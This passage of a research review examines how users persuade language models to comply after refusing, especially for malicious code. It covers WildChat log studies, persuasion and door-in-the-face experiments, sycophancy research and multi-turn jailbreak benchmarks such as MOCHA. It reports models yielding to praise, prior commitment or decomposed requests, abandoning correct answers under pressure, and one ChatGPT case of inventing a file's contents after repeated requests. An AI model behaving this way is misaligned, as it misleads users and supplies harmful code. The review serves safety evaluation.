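Some of the variation may come from how the researchers checked the cases. In the four categories that people read in full, code followed 61 of 241 refusals, or 25%. In the two that GPT-4o mini screened, it followed 51 of 1,618, or 3%. Human review removed many false alarms, as only about a quarter of the "cannot" cases the model flagged were genuine. But the researchers report no check on the conversations it didn't flag. If the model missed as many genuine cases as it found, code would have followed 163 refusals in total, or about 9%.

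### Which model refused

The study is unclear about where the refusals came from. In a separate experiment, the researchers sent four versions of the first messages from 1,126 WildChat conversations to five newer models from OpenAI, Cohere and Alibaba. Some of these models refused requests that ChatGPT had answered. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues introduce their refusal analysis, they say they selected conversations in which ChatGPT had written code but "the model refused to generate code in our replication experiment".

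In that experiment, each model received only one message and gave one reply. If the table counts those models' refusals, the later messages in each logged conversation can't show how anyone responded to a refusal, because users wrote them to ChatGPT, which had not refused.

Other details suggest that the refusals were in the original logs. The table covers 1,859 conversations, more than the 1,126 prompts in the experiment, and the researchers describe users who got code by sending another message after a refusal. They also published WildChat's own conversation identifiers for the confirmed cases.

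This second reading also has a problem, because the researchers chose the conversations for containing code. If ChatGPT had refused in its first reply, the code must have come later, so nearly every such conversation would count as a circumvention and the rate would be close to 100%. A rate of 6% means that either most of the refusals came after the code or in the same reply, or the count missed a great many cases.

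On either reading, the sample leaves out conversations in which ChatGPT refused and never wrote any code. Including them would lower the rate. The table also gives no number for users who asked again. It counts someone who left after one refusal the same as someone who asked five more times without success, so the rate among people who persisted could be much higher than 6%.

### Refusals that had nothing to do with harm

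More than half of the refusals fall in the "cannot" category, which mixes safety refusals with refusals of tasks that were too large or beyond the model's ability. One example in the study is a request for a complete banking system with no comments in the code. If ChatGPT then wrote just the login page, that would count as circumvention under the study's definition.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines WildChat conversations involving Python in which users expected the model to do something it could not, such as open a web page or run a program. A phrase search found that the model said it was unable to do something at least once in 138 of 450 such conversations.

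In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT to show the contents of a log file that did not exist. Its name was a placeholder in an example ChatGPT had written earlier. ChatGPT explained this at first, but after repeated requests it invented the file's contents and supplied a script for reading them. This is a rare logged example of persistence apparently overcoming a refusal when the user gave no new reason or purpose. It would count as circumvention under the definition in *WildCode Revisited*, though the only harm was that the user received made-up data. Persistence failed in another conversation, where a user asked over five turns for graphs of stock prices and the model said it could not create images.

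The reason a model gives for refusing may also be wrong. One user asked for a program to collect data from a website, and ChatGPT refused, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. According to *User Misconceptions*, the real obstacle was the model's lack of internet access. A search for policy language could easily count that reply as a policy refusal. The category has only 14 conversations, so a few replies like this would change what the 100% rate means.

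Even when a refusal did concern harm, the code that followed may have been harmless. Khanmohammadi and colleagues required only that the model wrote code after refusing, and they do not report whether it was the code the user originally wanted. Their illegality category includes requests to copy commercial software as well as requests to break into accounts. A user refused a copy of a commercial app might then have asked for an original app with similar features.

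The seven malware cases are the most relevant to harmful code. Seven out of 34 is 21%, but with so few conversations, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 37%, even if we generously assume that each conversation came from a different person.

### Praise in the logs

*WildCode Revisited* doesn't show how often users encouraged ChatGPT after a refusal, because it doesn't classify the messages that followed refusals by their wording. Elsewhere, it sorts follow-ups by programming task, such as fixing a bug or writing new code, but these labels don't separate praise from a repeated request, a new stated purpose or a smaller task.

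Other researchers could read the 112 published cases and classify the follow-ups themselves. To judge which follow-ups helped, they would also need the conversations in which users tried the same things and failed. If half of the successful users had praised the model, that wouldn't show that praise helped, because unsuccessful users might have praised it just as often.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied praise more directly, though not specifically in conversations about code. They used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from a website where people compare models. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise the model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing it. Many of the praised exchanges in the LMSYS collection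 were jailbreak attempts, in which users gave positive feedback to encourage the model to carry out harmful tasks.

Some people who try to jailbreak models do use encouragement, but in these examples the praise came after the model had answered, much as it did in the long sessions that Cisco Talos described. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the praise made the next answer more likely to be harmful, or report how often users tried it. Their method of finding praise was also rough. They used GPT-4o mini to label each user message as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, and on fully labelled conversations its labels matched those of human readers only 55% of the time.

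The same study found that refusals made up less than 1% of the sampled replies in WildChat and about 2.5% in LMSYS. They were no more common among replies that drew complaints than among others. Liu and colleagues conclude that users generally complain about poor answers rather than about refusals. That fits the data, but users who are refused may leave without complaining, and a count of complaints would miss them.

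### What a conversation log leaves out

Anyone reading a log can see what people typed but has to guess why. *User Misconceptions* points out that someone may end a conversation because they got what they wanted or because they gave up, and the transcript often looks the same in both cases.

A user who is refused may also start a new conversation and ask again, or try another company's chatbot. WildChat would record the new conversation separately, so the first attempt would look like a final refusal and the second like a request that succeeded at once. Researchers can try to link the two through the user's IP address, which WildChat stores in scrambled form. But several people can share one address, and one person's address can change even during a conversation.

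The users are not a random sample of programmers or attackers. They had agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, which gives anyone planning a serious crime a good reason to go elsewhere. The free service may also have attracted people who wanted to test its limits, and Zhao and colleagues found more toxic messages in WildChat than in the five other collections they compared. Khanmohammadi and colleagues worked from 837,989 conversations, about a fifth fewer than Zhao and colleagues report. They don't explain the difference, which would matter if it came from removing conversations with harmful content.

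### Newer models

The newest models in the *WildCode Revisited* logs date from January 2024. Later models may word their refusals differently, so the same search could miss many of them. About half of the models whose replies Li and colleagues collected apologised little or not at all, so a search for apologies would undercount their refusals.

Most recent studies of refusals have not examined what users do next. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of answers written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. This suggests a motive for asking again, but the refusals concerned factual questions, and the researchers measured satisfaction, not what people would have typed next. *Useless but Safe?*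 (2026) continues the conversation after a refusal, using a language model to play a user with a legitimate purpose. The model follows written instructions, so its replies can't show how often real users choose each approach.

Studies of chat logs have tended to leave out refusals. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyses 100,000 WildChat conversations, but its sample excludes those that ended in an immediate refusal and those labelled as adversarial, which are the ones most needed to study persistence. *WildCode Revisited* tested newer models in an experiment and found that Cohere's refused most often and Alibaba's least, but it sent them only first messages.

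No published study appears to have measured how real users respond when these newer models refuse to write code. A larger release of WildChat, which contains conversations up to July 2025, has some of the data needed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, uses that release only up to September 2024. The later data contain huge spikes in daily conversations and much activity that does not look like conversation, which researchers would have to remove before counting refusals.

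## Experiments on wording and repeated requests

A model that writes harmful code on the fifth request may have responded to the user's encouragement, or it may just comply with that request occasionally. Researchers can't tell which from case reports and logs, but they can by experiment, repeating the conversation many times and varying the wording.

### What repetition alone can achieve

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. The chance of ten refusals in a row is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so ten attempts produce at least one success about 40% of the time. A chart of the cumulative success rate would rise from 5% to 40%, which looks as if repetition makes the model more likely to comply, even though the tenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

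The 5% might also be an average over very different requests. If the model never grants half of them and grants the other half 10% of the time, a single attempt still succeeds 5% of the time on average. Ten attempts now succeed on only about 33% of requests, because repetition is wasted on the half that the model never grants. In general, if request *i* succeeds at a rate *p<sub>i</sub>* per attempt, the expected success rate after *k* attempts is the average over all requests of

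*1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>k</sup>*

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines how this average changes with more attempts at benchmark problems. For any single problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially. Across a whole benchmark, success can improve much more slowly, following a power law, and the paper proves that this depends on how many problems have single-attempt success rates close to zero. The average success rate for one attempt therefore isn't enough to predict the rate for ten.

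A more informative figure is how often the model complies at the next turn in conversations where it has refused so far. In the first example this rate stays at 5%. In the second it falls to about 3% by the tenth attempt, because a growing share of the remaining requests are ones the model never grants. Independent repetition can't make the rate rise, so a rise would mean that something in the conversation was changing the model's behaviour, though that could be a reworded request or a new stated purpose as easily as encouragement. Automated attacks raise the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues note that a multi-turn method may score higher simply because it has a larger search budget.

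Real refusals vary from one attempt to the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). A judging model classed each reply as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one verdict across the 20 tries. Most prompts were refused every time, which resembles the second example more than the first. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies fell in the same category. By that measure, 22% of the 118 prompts about hacking were unstable, compared with 89% of those about copyrighted text. Some of the apparent variation came from inconsistency in the judging model's verdicts.

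Larsen sent each prompt as a new conversation, so the results don't show whether attempts remain independent when an earlier refusal is in the history.

### The "Call Me A Jerk" experiment

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven principles of persuasion from social psychology would make GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, comply with requests it often refused. The two requests, neither of which involved code, were to insult the user and to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that the researchers treated as a restricted drug.

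For each principle, the researchers wrote a treatment prompt that used it and a control prompt that left it out or neutralised it, matching the two in length, tone and context. They ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations of two requests, seven principles and two conditions, or 28,000 in all. They checked a smaller sample by hand, then used a language model to judge whether each reply complied. Average compliance was 33.3% in the control conversations and 72.0% in the treatment conversations.

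| Principle | Difference between treatment and control | Insult: control → treatment | Drug: control → treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The user cites an AI expert instead of someone who knows nothing about AI | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% |
| Commitment | The model first grants a milder request | 18.8% → 100.0% | 0.7% → 100.0% |
| Liking | The user praises the model instead of humans | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% |
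| Reciprocity | The user claims to have spent more time helping the model | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% |
| Scarcity | The user sets a short deadline instead of none | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% |
| Social proof | The user claims that most other models complied, instead of few | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% |
| Unity | The user describes the model as family | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% |
| Average | | 28.1% → 67.4% | 38.5% → 76.5% |

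Prior commitment had the largest effect. When the model had first used a gentler insult, or explained how to make a harmless flavouring, it complied with the target request every time. The control conversations had no earlier exchange, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the milder request from the effect of having any previous turn. More importantly for follow-ups after a refusal, the model had just complied with a similar request. If models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, an initial refusal should make them less likely to comply with the next request.

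Liking is the principle closest to encouragement. Praise raised compliance with the insult request by 21 percentage points, which is evidence that kind words can increase compliance when the rest of the prompt stays the same. It could hardly raise compliance with the drug request, because the control prompt already succeeded 99.9% of the time.

The model complied in 0.7% of conversations when asked for the drug with no surrounding text, but almost always complied when the request followed some praise for humans and was presented as a favour and a chemistry question. Neither control prompt contained the persuasion principle under test, yet the difference between them is as large as the effect of prior commitment. A sentence of encouragement may therefore change a reply for reasons other than the encouragement, and running one wording a thousand times can't show whether another wording would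 have the same effect.

The researchers acknowledge that their results are specific to these prompts and don't show which principle is strongest. When they added three more insults and two more drugs, for a total of 70,000 conversations, the average effect fell to 28 points. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the ranking of the others varied by request.

The effect was smaller still in a pilot with the larger GPT-4o. Of 49 combinations of request and principle, 12 had control prompts that always succeeded, and 10 had no successes in either condition. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Across all 49, the average gain is at most about 6 points, because the other 22 had no room to improve or showed no effect.

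### The same principles on newer models

Meincke and colleagues now describe the 2025 study as preliminary. Its successor, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked how to make six regulated substances, which they chose from those that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and condition, for a total of 126,000.

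Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Prior commitment again had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, while praise had one of the smallest, raising it from 19% to 26%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The models' written reasoning sometimes included remarks about the tactic, such as "The user is trying to butter me up".

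Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that newer models appear harder to sway. The average effect fell from almost 39 points to 16, but the requests, prompts and scoring method also changed. A fair comparison would give the old and new models the same test.

The effect of praise can also be roughly compared with that of asking again. If every request in the control condition had a 19% chance of success, two independent attempts would succeed 34% of the time. The second attempt would add 15 points, about twice as much as praise did. But the 19% is an average over easier and harder requests, so the true gain from a second attempt would be smaller, possibly smaller than the gain from praise. The study tried each target request only once, so it can't show which gain is larger. In the published examples, the praise also comes in the same message as the request, before the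 model can refuse.

### Asking for less after a refusal

The experiment closest to a real follow-up is in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). In August 2026, it tested nine commercial models with what psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for something smaller.

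Every conversation ended with the same small request, and only the preceding turn varied. The user made the request directly, after the model had refused a larger version, after it had answered a harmless question on the same topic, or after it had refused a large request on a different topic. In the main test's 60 requests, the user asked which institution of a certain kind the model thought deserved a particular criticism. In the larger version, the user demanded a ranking of every such institution, a claim that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult for anyone who disagreed. Each model responded to every request ten times in each condition. Two judging models from other companies scored the final reply without seeing the earlier turns, and a reply counted as compliant only if both agreed.

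| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing a larger version | Change from asking directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
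| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 (not significant) |

Following a refused request with a smaller one raised compliance in four of Anthropic's five models, but lowered it in the fifth and in the largest models tested from OpenAI and Google. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, but making a larger request first, which was refused, raised one model's rate and lowered the other's.

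The refusal on a different topic helps explain why. Without a concession, an earlier refusal in the conversation lowered compliance significantly on five models, by 12 to 31 points, and raised it on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. On all nine models, compliance was higher after refusal of the related request than after refusal of the unrelated one. So the concession helped on every model, but on some it did not fully offset the effect of having refused. For most of these models, a follow-up is probably less likely to work than a fresh attempt, and treating attempts as independent would overstate a persistent user's chance of success. But Jordan did not test the simplest form of persistence, sending the same request again.

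Jordan also cites a multilingual study by Singhania and colleagues (2025), in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% of the time when the first reply was a refusal. This fits the idea that one refusal makes the next more likely. The same gap would appear if models refused the more harmful requests at the start and kept refusing them, as in the example where half the requests never succeed.

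The harmless question lowered compliance on every model, which doesn't fit the theory that a friendly start makes a model more likely to comply. Jordan points out that a milder version of the same request had the opposite effect on GPT-5 mini. In the 2026 persuasion study, a prior commitment raised the share of requests that this model didn't refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%. The two experiments used different requests, but they suggest that the effect of a successful first exchange depends on its content.

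These gains did not carry over to the requests most like malicious code. Jordan ran a second test on six models, using prompts from public benchmarks that each model had refused on some tries and answered on others. Most of these asked for something usable, such as instructions, a script or a message to send. Asking for less after a refusal produced no significant gain on any model, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. But when Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same subject, with no earlier conversation, the models answered 263 of them on all four tries. Those answers did not give the user the code. The test excluded the most clearly harmful prompts, so its results apply to borderline requests and don't show how models would respond to a request for working malware.

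### Pushback and sycophancy

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or please users at the expense of accuracy, offers more evidence on social pressure. In 2023 the FlipFlop experiment asked models a question and then challenged their answers with a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" *Certainty robustness* (2026) attributes models' changing their answers after such challenges to training that leads them to treat a challenge as a sign of error, even when they were right.

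Later results differ on which kind of pressure is strongest. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that asserting a wrong answer produced sycophantic answers 57.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% for appeals to authority and 39.8% for appeals to what other people think. It concludes that the framing of pressure matters less than its presence. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) instead identifies flattery and appeals to status as the strongest triggers, and found that moral arguments consistently reduced sycophancy. The two papers used different tasks and measures. Also, even a bare assertion tells the model which answer the user prefers, so it isn't equivalent to asking the question again.

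The choice of model may matter more than the wording. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven frontier models arguments against their own answers, and the models differed greatly in how often they abandoned correct answers. The results depended more on which model received the argument than on which model wrote it.

A model that changes its answer hasn't necessarily been convinced by the argument. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Qwen3-32B sometimes reached the correct answer in its reasoning under repeated pressure and then gave the wrong one. Two other models rarely changed their answers on the same material. The mismatch between Qwen3-32B's reasoning and its answers is another reason to be cautious about the self-doubt in Claude's displayed reasoning in the Mindgard case.

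These findings may not apply to refusals. When a user disputes a fact, the disagreement is some evidence that the model was wrong, so reconsidering can be reasonable, but repeating a request for malware provides no such evidence. Giving way after a refusal also means producing a program that training discouraged, rather than switching from one answer to another.

EmotionPrompt (2023) added emotional encouragement to prompts for harmless tasks to improve the answers. Even if encouragement improves those answers, it may not make a model comply with a request it has refused. In their 2025 study, Meincke and colleagues still listed the effect of warm encouragement on performance as a question for future research.

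The method in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) may be the most useful of all this work for studying follow-ups. The researchers ask a model for a moral verdict, save its answer, and replay the same exchange with ten different follow-ups. Nine include a line of pressure, such as bare disagreement or an insult, and the tenth only asks for the verdict again. Since every version asks a second question, any difference between the nine and the tenth comes from the added line.

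### An experiment that could isolate encouragement

The same method could be applied to harmful code. Researchers would collect real refusals to a varied set of requests, save each conversation at that point, and assign copies at random to four groups:

| Group | What the model receives next |
|---|---|
| Encouragement | Praise or reassurance, followed by the original request |
| Neutral repetition | The original request alone |
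| Irrelevant message | A remark of similar length on another subject, followed by the original request |
| Fresh start | The original request in a new conversation, with no refusal in the history |

No experiment of this kind on harmful code appears to have been published. Jordan's experiment comes closest because it begins with real refusals and includes good controls, but it tests a smaller request instead of kind words. The Cato Networks experiment had no comparison group.

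Comparing a fresh start with neutral repetition would measure the effect of having the refusal in the conversation. If encouragement outperformed neutral repetition but did no better than the irrelevant message, the extra text would explain the gain, whatever its tone. Encouragement would need to outperform both to show an effect of its own. Each group would need several wordings because the control prompts in "Call Me A Jerk" differed so much from one another. The request and its stated purpose would have to be identical across the groups.

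All four groups would get the same number of attempts, say five, with a new random draw each time. In the first three groups, every refusal would stay in the conversation, while the fresh-start group would begin each attempt with an empty history. The researchers would report total compliance, as well as compliance at each turn among conversations that had not yet succeeded. Judges would see only the request and the reply, and assess whether the code did what was asked, regardless of how the reply was worded. The researchers would need to put blocks by a provider's separate safety filter in their own category.

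Jordan and the 2026 persuasion study both concentrated on requests that models sometimes grant, where an effect is easiest to detect. If models refuse most malware requests every time, such a sample would exaggerate the effect on malware requests in general, so the experiment should also include requests that models always refuse and report them separately. Adding a matched set of legitimate programming requests that models wrongly refuse would show whether encouragement mainly gets models to write harmful code or also gets them to help with legitimate work.

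Such a study would be affordable. It would need about 430 independent conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% on a single follow-up, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. Repeated runs of the same request are not independent. Jordan found that precision depended mainly on the number of different requests, so 430 requests tried once would be far more informative than ten requests tried 43 times each.

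## Benchmarks of malicious coding requests over several turns

Benchmarks of malicious coding requests give many models the same list of requests and report how often each one refuses. Researchers build them to compare models, whereas the experiment outlined above would compare follow-ups. A few benchmarks use several turns, but the user in them rarely reacts to a refusal, so they provide little evidence about persistence.

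### How a benchmark works

The researchers begin with a list of programs that a model should decline to write, usually sorted by type of malware. For a test with several turns, they may write all the user's messages beforehand or use an attacking program that generates each new message based on the model's last reply. A judge then sorts the model's replies into refusals and usable harmful code.

Each of these choices affects the result. A script written beforehand can't adapt to a refusal, but an attacking program can, unless it rolls the conversation back and removes the refusal. Searching for refusal phrases is as unreliable here as it was in the WildChat logs, and a judge that only reads the code can't confirm that the code runs.

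### MOCHA

MOCHA, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is the main benchmark of malicious coding requests over several turns. The team first described it in a preprint, *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025), and then in a conference paper, *MOCHA* (Wahed, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which reports the same main results.

The researchers chose 13 types of malware, including ransomware, spyware and keyloggers, and compiled 387 short phrases describing variants of them. The language model DeepSeek-R1 expanded the phrases into 1,821 plain requests. It then disguised these requests as 5,430 single-message jailbreaks and separately split them into 3,601 conversations of up to five messages each. The total is about 10,850 prompts, which the paper rounds to 10,000.

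The conversations use decomposition, so each message asks for only one component of the program. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled each message by how suspicious the conversation had become by then, on a four-step scale from benign to malicious. Every conversation had to include at least two of the four labels, so many begin with ordinary programming and end with a request whose purpose is obvious. A model that complies with the last message may have recognised the purpose and continued anyway, so compliance doesn't always mean that decomposition hid the purpose.

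Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models on two sets of 200 prompts. One set was a random mixture of malware types. The other contained only logic bombs, which are programs that lie dormant until a date or event triggers them. The researchers included this set because they wanted to test a category they had kept out of their training data. The table shows the share of prompts that each of 11 models refused.

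| Model | Mixed malware | Logic bombs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 66.0% | 43.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (open) | 60.0% | 38.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.5% | 40.0% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50.5% | 28.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 27.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 22.5% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 24.5% | 21.5% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.5% | 11.5% | 17.0% |
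| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.5% | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| Mistral Large (open) | 6.0% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| StableCode 3B (open) | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The paper's headline averages run from 13.0% to 54.5% for closed models and from 2.5% to 49.0% for open ones. Logic bombs are only one of the 13 types but make up half of each average, and all 20 models refused them less often than the mixture, so the first column is a better guide to malware in general. With 200 prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the half-point gap between GPT-4o and its smaller version is too small to show a real difference.

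Most models refused the plain requests fairly often, the disguised single messages much less often, and the conversations least often. The three largest drops in refusal rate between the disguised messages and the conversations were 54.1 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 45.0 for GPT-4o and 37.5 for a Claude Haiku model. About a third of MOCHA's prompts are conversations, so a random set of 200 would contain about 66 of them. If the comparison rests on sets of that size, each drop is uncertain by more than ten points, but drops this large are still unlikely to be chance.

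These benchmarks don't measure the effect of encouragement. In a MOCHA conversation, the user asks for something different at each turn, and by the last turn the model has usually supplied several components. In the persuasion experiments, getting the model to grant a milder request first had the largest effect of any principle tested, so earlier compliance might by itself explain much of the drop in refusals. To find out, researchers would have to send the final message of each conversation alone and compare the answers with those from the full conversations.

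Two of MOCHA's 17 jailbreak strategies resemble encouragement or persistence after a refusal. One is reassurance, and the other is repeating or rephrasing a request until the model complies. DeepSeek-R1 received five randomly drawn strategies for each conversation, but according to an appendix to the preprint, half of the conversations use none. Zhou and colleagues break down their results by type of malware and type of prompt, but not by strategy, so the effect of reassurance remains unknown.

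Persistence in MOCHA is also only simulated. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the conversations beforehand and that the messages don't adapt to the model's replies. If a model refuses the second message and the test continues, the third message asks for the next component as though the model had supplied the last one. This would be an accidental follow-up to a refusal, and the researchers don't report how often it happened or how the models answered. They also don't explain how they combine verdicts on separate replies, so it is unclear whether a model counts as having refused if it helps with two harmless components and refuses the third, which they say is how a good model should behave.

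The judge combined a search for refusal phrases, a search for code, and a language model instructed to act as a security analyst. It counted any assistance as a violation, including partial code and verbal guidance, even with disclaimers. An answer that stayed general, as OpenAI's newer training encourages, could therefore count as a violation. No one ran the code, so some violations may involve code that doesn't work.

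The test sets contain no harmless conversations that look suspicious. Zhou and colleagues did measure how well each model solved standard programming problems, but those problems are unrelated to security. A model that refused every request mentioning malware, including those from teachers and analysts, would therefore score perfectly on MOCHA despite its over-refusal.

### What thirteen collections measure

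*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen public collections of malicious coding requests released between 2023 and 2025. Young and Moody searched for collections up to 6 May 2026 and kept only those that test whether a model refuses to write malicious programs. They therefore excluded many "code security" benchmarks that look for accidental flaws in code written for innocent requests.

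Ten of the thirteen collections consist only of single messages. Only MOCHA is classified as multi-turn. The other two, RedCode and JAWS-Bench, test coding agents, which are programs that let a model read files, edit them and run commands in a loop.

By this classification, no collection is designed to test what happens when a user follows up on an explicit refusal. Young and Moody don't discuss this, but it follows from how the collections work. Single-message tests have no follow-up, MOCHA's messages are fixed in advance, and agent tests normally start with one instruction and then leave the agent to work. JAWS-Bench comes close unintentionally, because its agent software replies automatically when the model refuses.

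Young and Moody's classification is open to dispute. They say that no collection combines several turns with jailbreak disguises, but half of MOCHA's conversations do. They also list an earlier collection, MCGTest, as single-turn, while the MOCHA team marks it as multi-turn. A collection built around follow-ups to refusals could also have appeared since May 2026. Still, Young and Moody examined each collection's turn structure, so they are unlikely to have missed one that already existed.

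Young and Moody argue that refusal rates from different collections shouldn't be compared, and decline to pool them. Results from the MOCHA team support this, because the team ran the same models on several collections. These are the shares refused by three of the open models before any extra training:

| Collection | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, coding requests | 100.0% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
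| HarmBench, coding requests | 90.9% | 77.3% | 45.5% |
| Malicious GPT | 95.6% | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| RMCBench | 66.4% | 12.9% | 9.4% |
| MOCHA, average | 49.0% | 20.5% | 3.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B refuses nearly all requests in some collections and very few in others. The order of difficulty also depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues present MOCHA as harder than the other collections, and it is for Qwen and DeepSeek, but Llama refused more of MOCHA than of RMCBench.

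Refusal rates depend partly on the form of the request. Across the 11 models in RMCBench's original study, the refusal rate was 40% when the user described a program in words and 12% when the user supplied existing code for the model to work on. The overall rate of 29% therefore depends on how many requests of each kind the benchmark contains. In MalwareBench, 29 models refused an average of 61% of plain requests for malicious code, but 40% after the researchers disguised the requests with standard jailbreak methods.

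Some collections also mix requests for code with requests for information. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished tests of 13 coding models, in which every model refused harmful requests for information more often than matching requests for programs, by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points. A collection with a larger share of requests for information would therefore make all of these models look safer. The 1,559 requests in another collection, Innoc2Scam-bench, read like a developer's ordinary work, so refusal isn't the right response. The harm comes from models inserting the addresses of scam websites into the code, which they did in 12.7% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model.

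The labels are another source of error. None of the thirteen collections reports how closely independent raters agreed on which replies were refusals. But in MalwareBench, three specialists graded 300 replies, and the best automated judge matched them about 80% of the time. An error rate of about 20% is larger than many of the differences between models ranked next to each other in such tables.

The collections also concentrate on familiar threats. Young and Moody sorted the prompts into 22 categories and found that trojans, data theft, spyware, ransomware and phishing were well covered. Attacks on firmware, connected devices and the software supply chain had little coverage, and some had barely any before August 2025. A model might have learned to refuse requests involving the familiar threats and still help with the others.

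All 20 models in MOCHA's tests date from January 2025 or earlier, so these figures are limited evidence of how current models behave. A new model's system card may give a more recent refusal rate, but the developer that trained the model usually also chooses the requests and the judge. That rate is hard to compare with others for the same reasons, and outsiders can't check it without the requests.

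### What changes when the rules are fixed

Collections with fixed messages at least test every model in the same way, but attacking programs provide no such common basis for comparison. Zhang and colleagues' GPT-4o results, given earlier, showed how far a smaller budget or a stricter judge can lower a success rate. Their benchmark, MT-JailBench, uses general harmful requests rather than coding tasks, but the same measurement problem applies to both.

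The table gives the attack success rates of the same five methods, labelled A to E, against GPT-5. The common budget allows ten exchanges, no restarts and at most three retries per turn. Where three judges were used, an attack counted as a success only if all three agreed.

| Method | Original rules and judge | Common budget only | Three judges only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
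| B | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| C | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| D | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| E | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

B had looked more than three times as effective as A under the original rules, but with both controls applied, A came out ahead, as it had on GPT-4o. D kept nearly all of its success under the smaller budget and then lost it when three judges had to agree, so the change in judging accounts for most of its drop. The smaller budget affected C more than the change in judging did.

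With the controls in place, the gap between the best and worst method shrank from 57 points to 18 on GPT-5 but grew from 28 points to 50 on GPT-4o. Some methods do work better than others, but the published figures are a poor guide to which. Small differences deserve little weight. Method A's success rate against GPT-4o rose by five points when its budget was cut, probably because of chance or the change in retry rules.

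Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between methods, one at a time, starting from method A. Changing how the method wrote its messages had the largest effect. Changing how it revised a failed message, or how it decided when to go back, had a moderate effect. The two methods that used the model's previous reply to write each message were the strongest under the controls, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why. The wording of a follow-up can therefore matter, as well as the number of attempts. But these methods also change the topic, framing and size of the request as they go, so the experiment doesn't show whether a friendly tone has any effect.

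Zhang and colleagues also tested resampling, which means repeating an attack and relying on chance to produce a different result. They repeatedly ran whole attacks in two versions. One kept the same general strategy and let the messages vary by chance, while the other took a new strategy from a prepared list for every run. The single-strategy version reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The other climbed more slowly to about the same level, so varying the strategy added little over repeating one good strategy.

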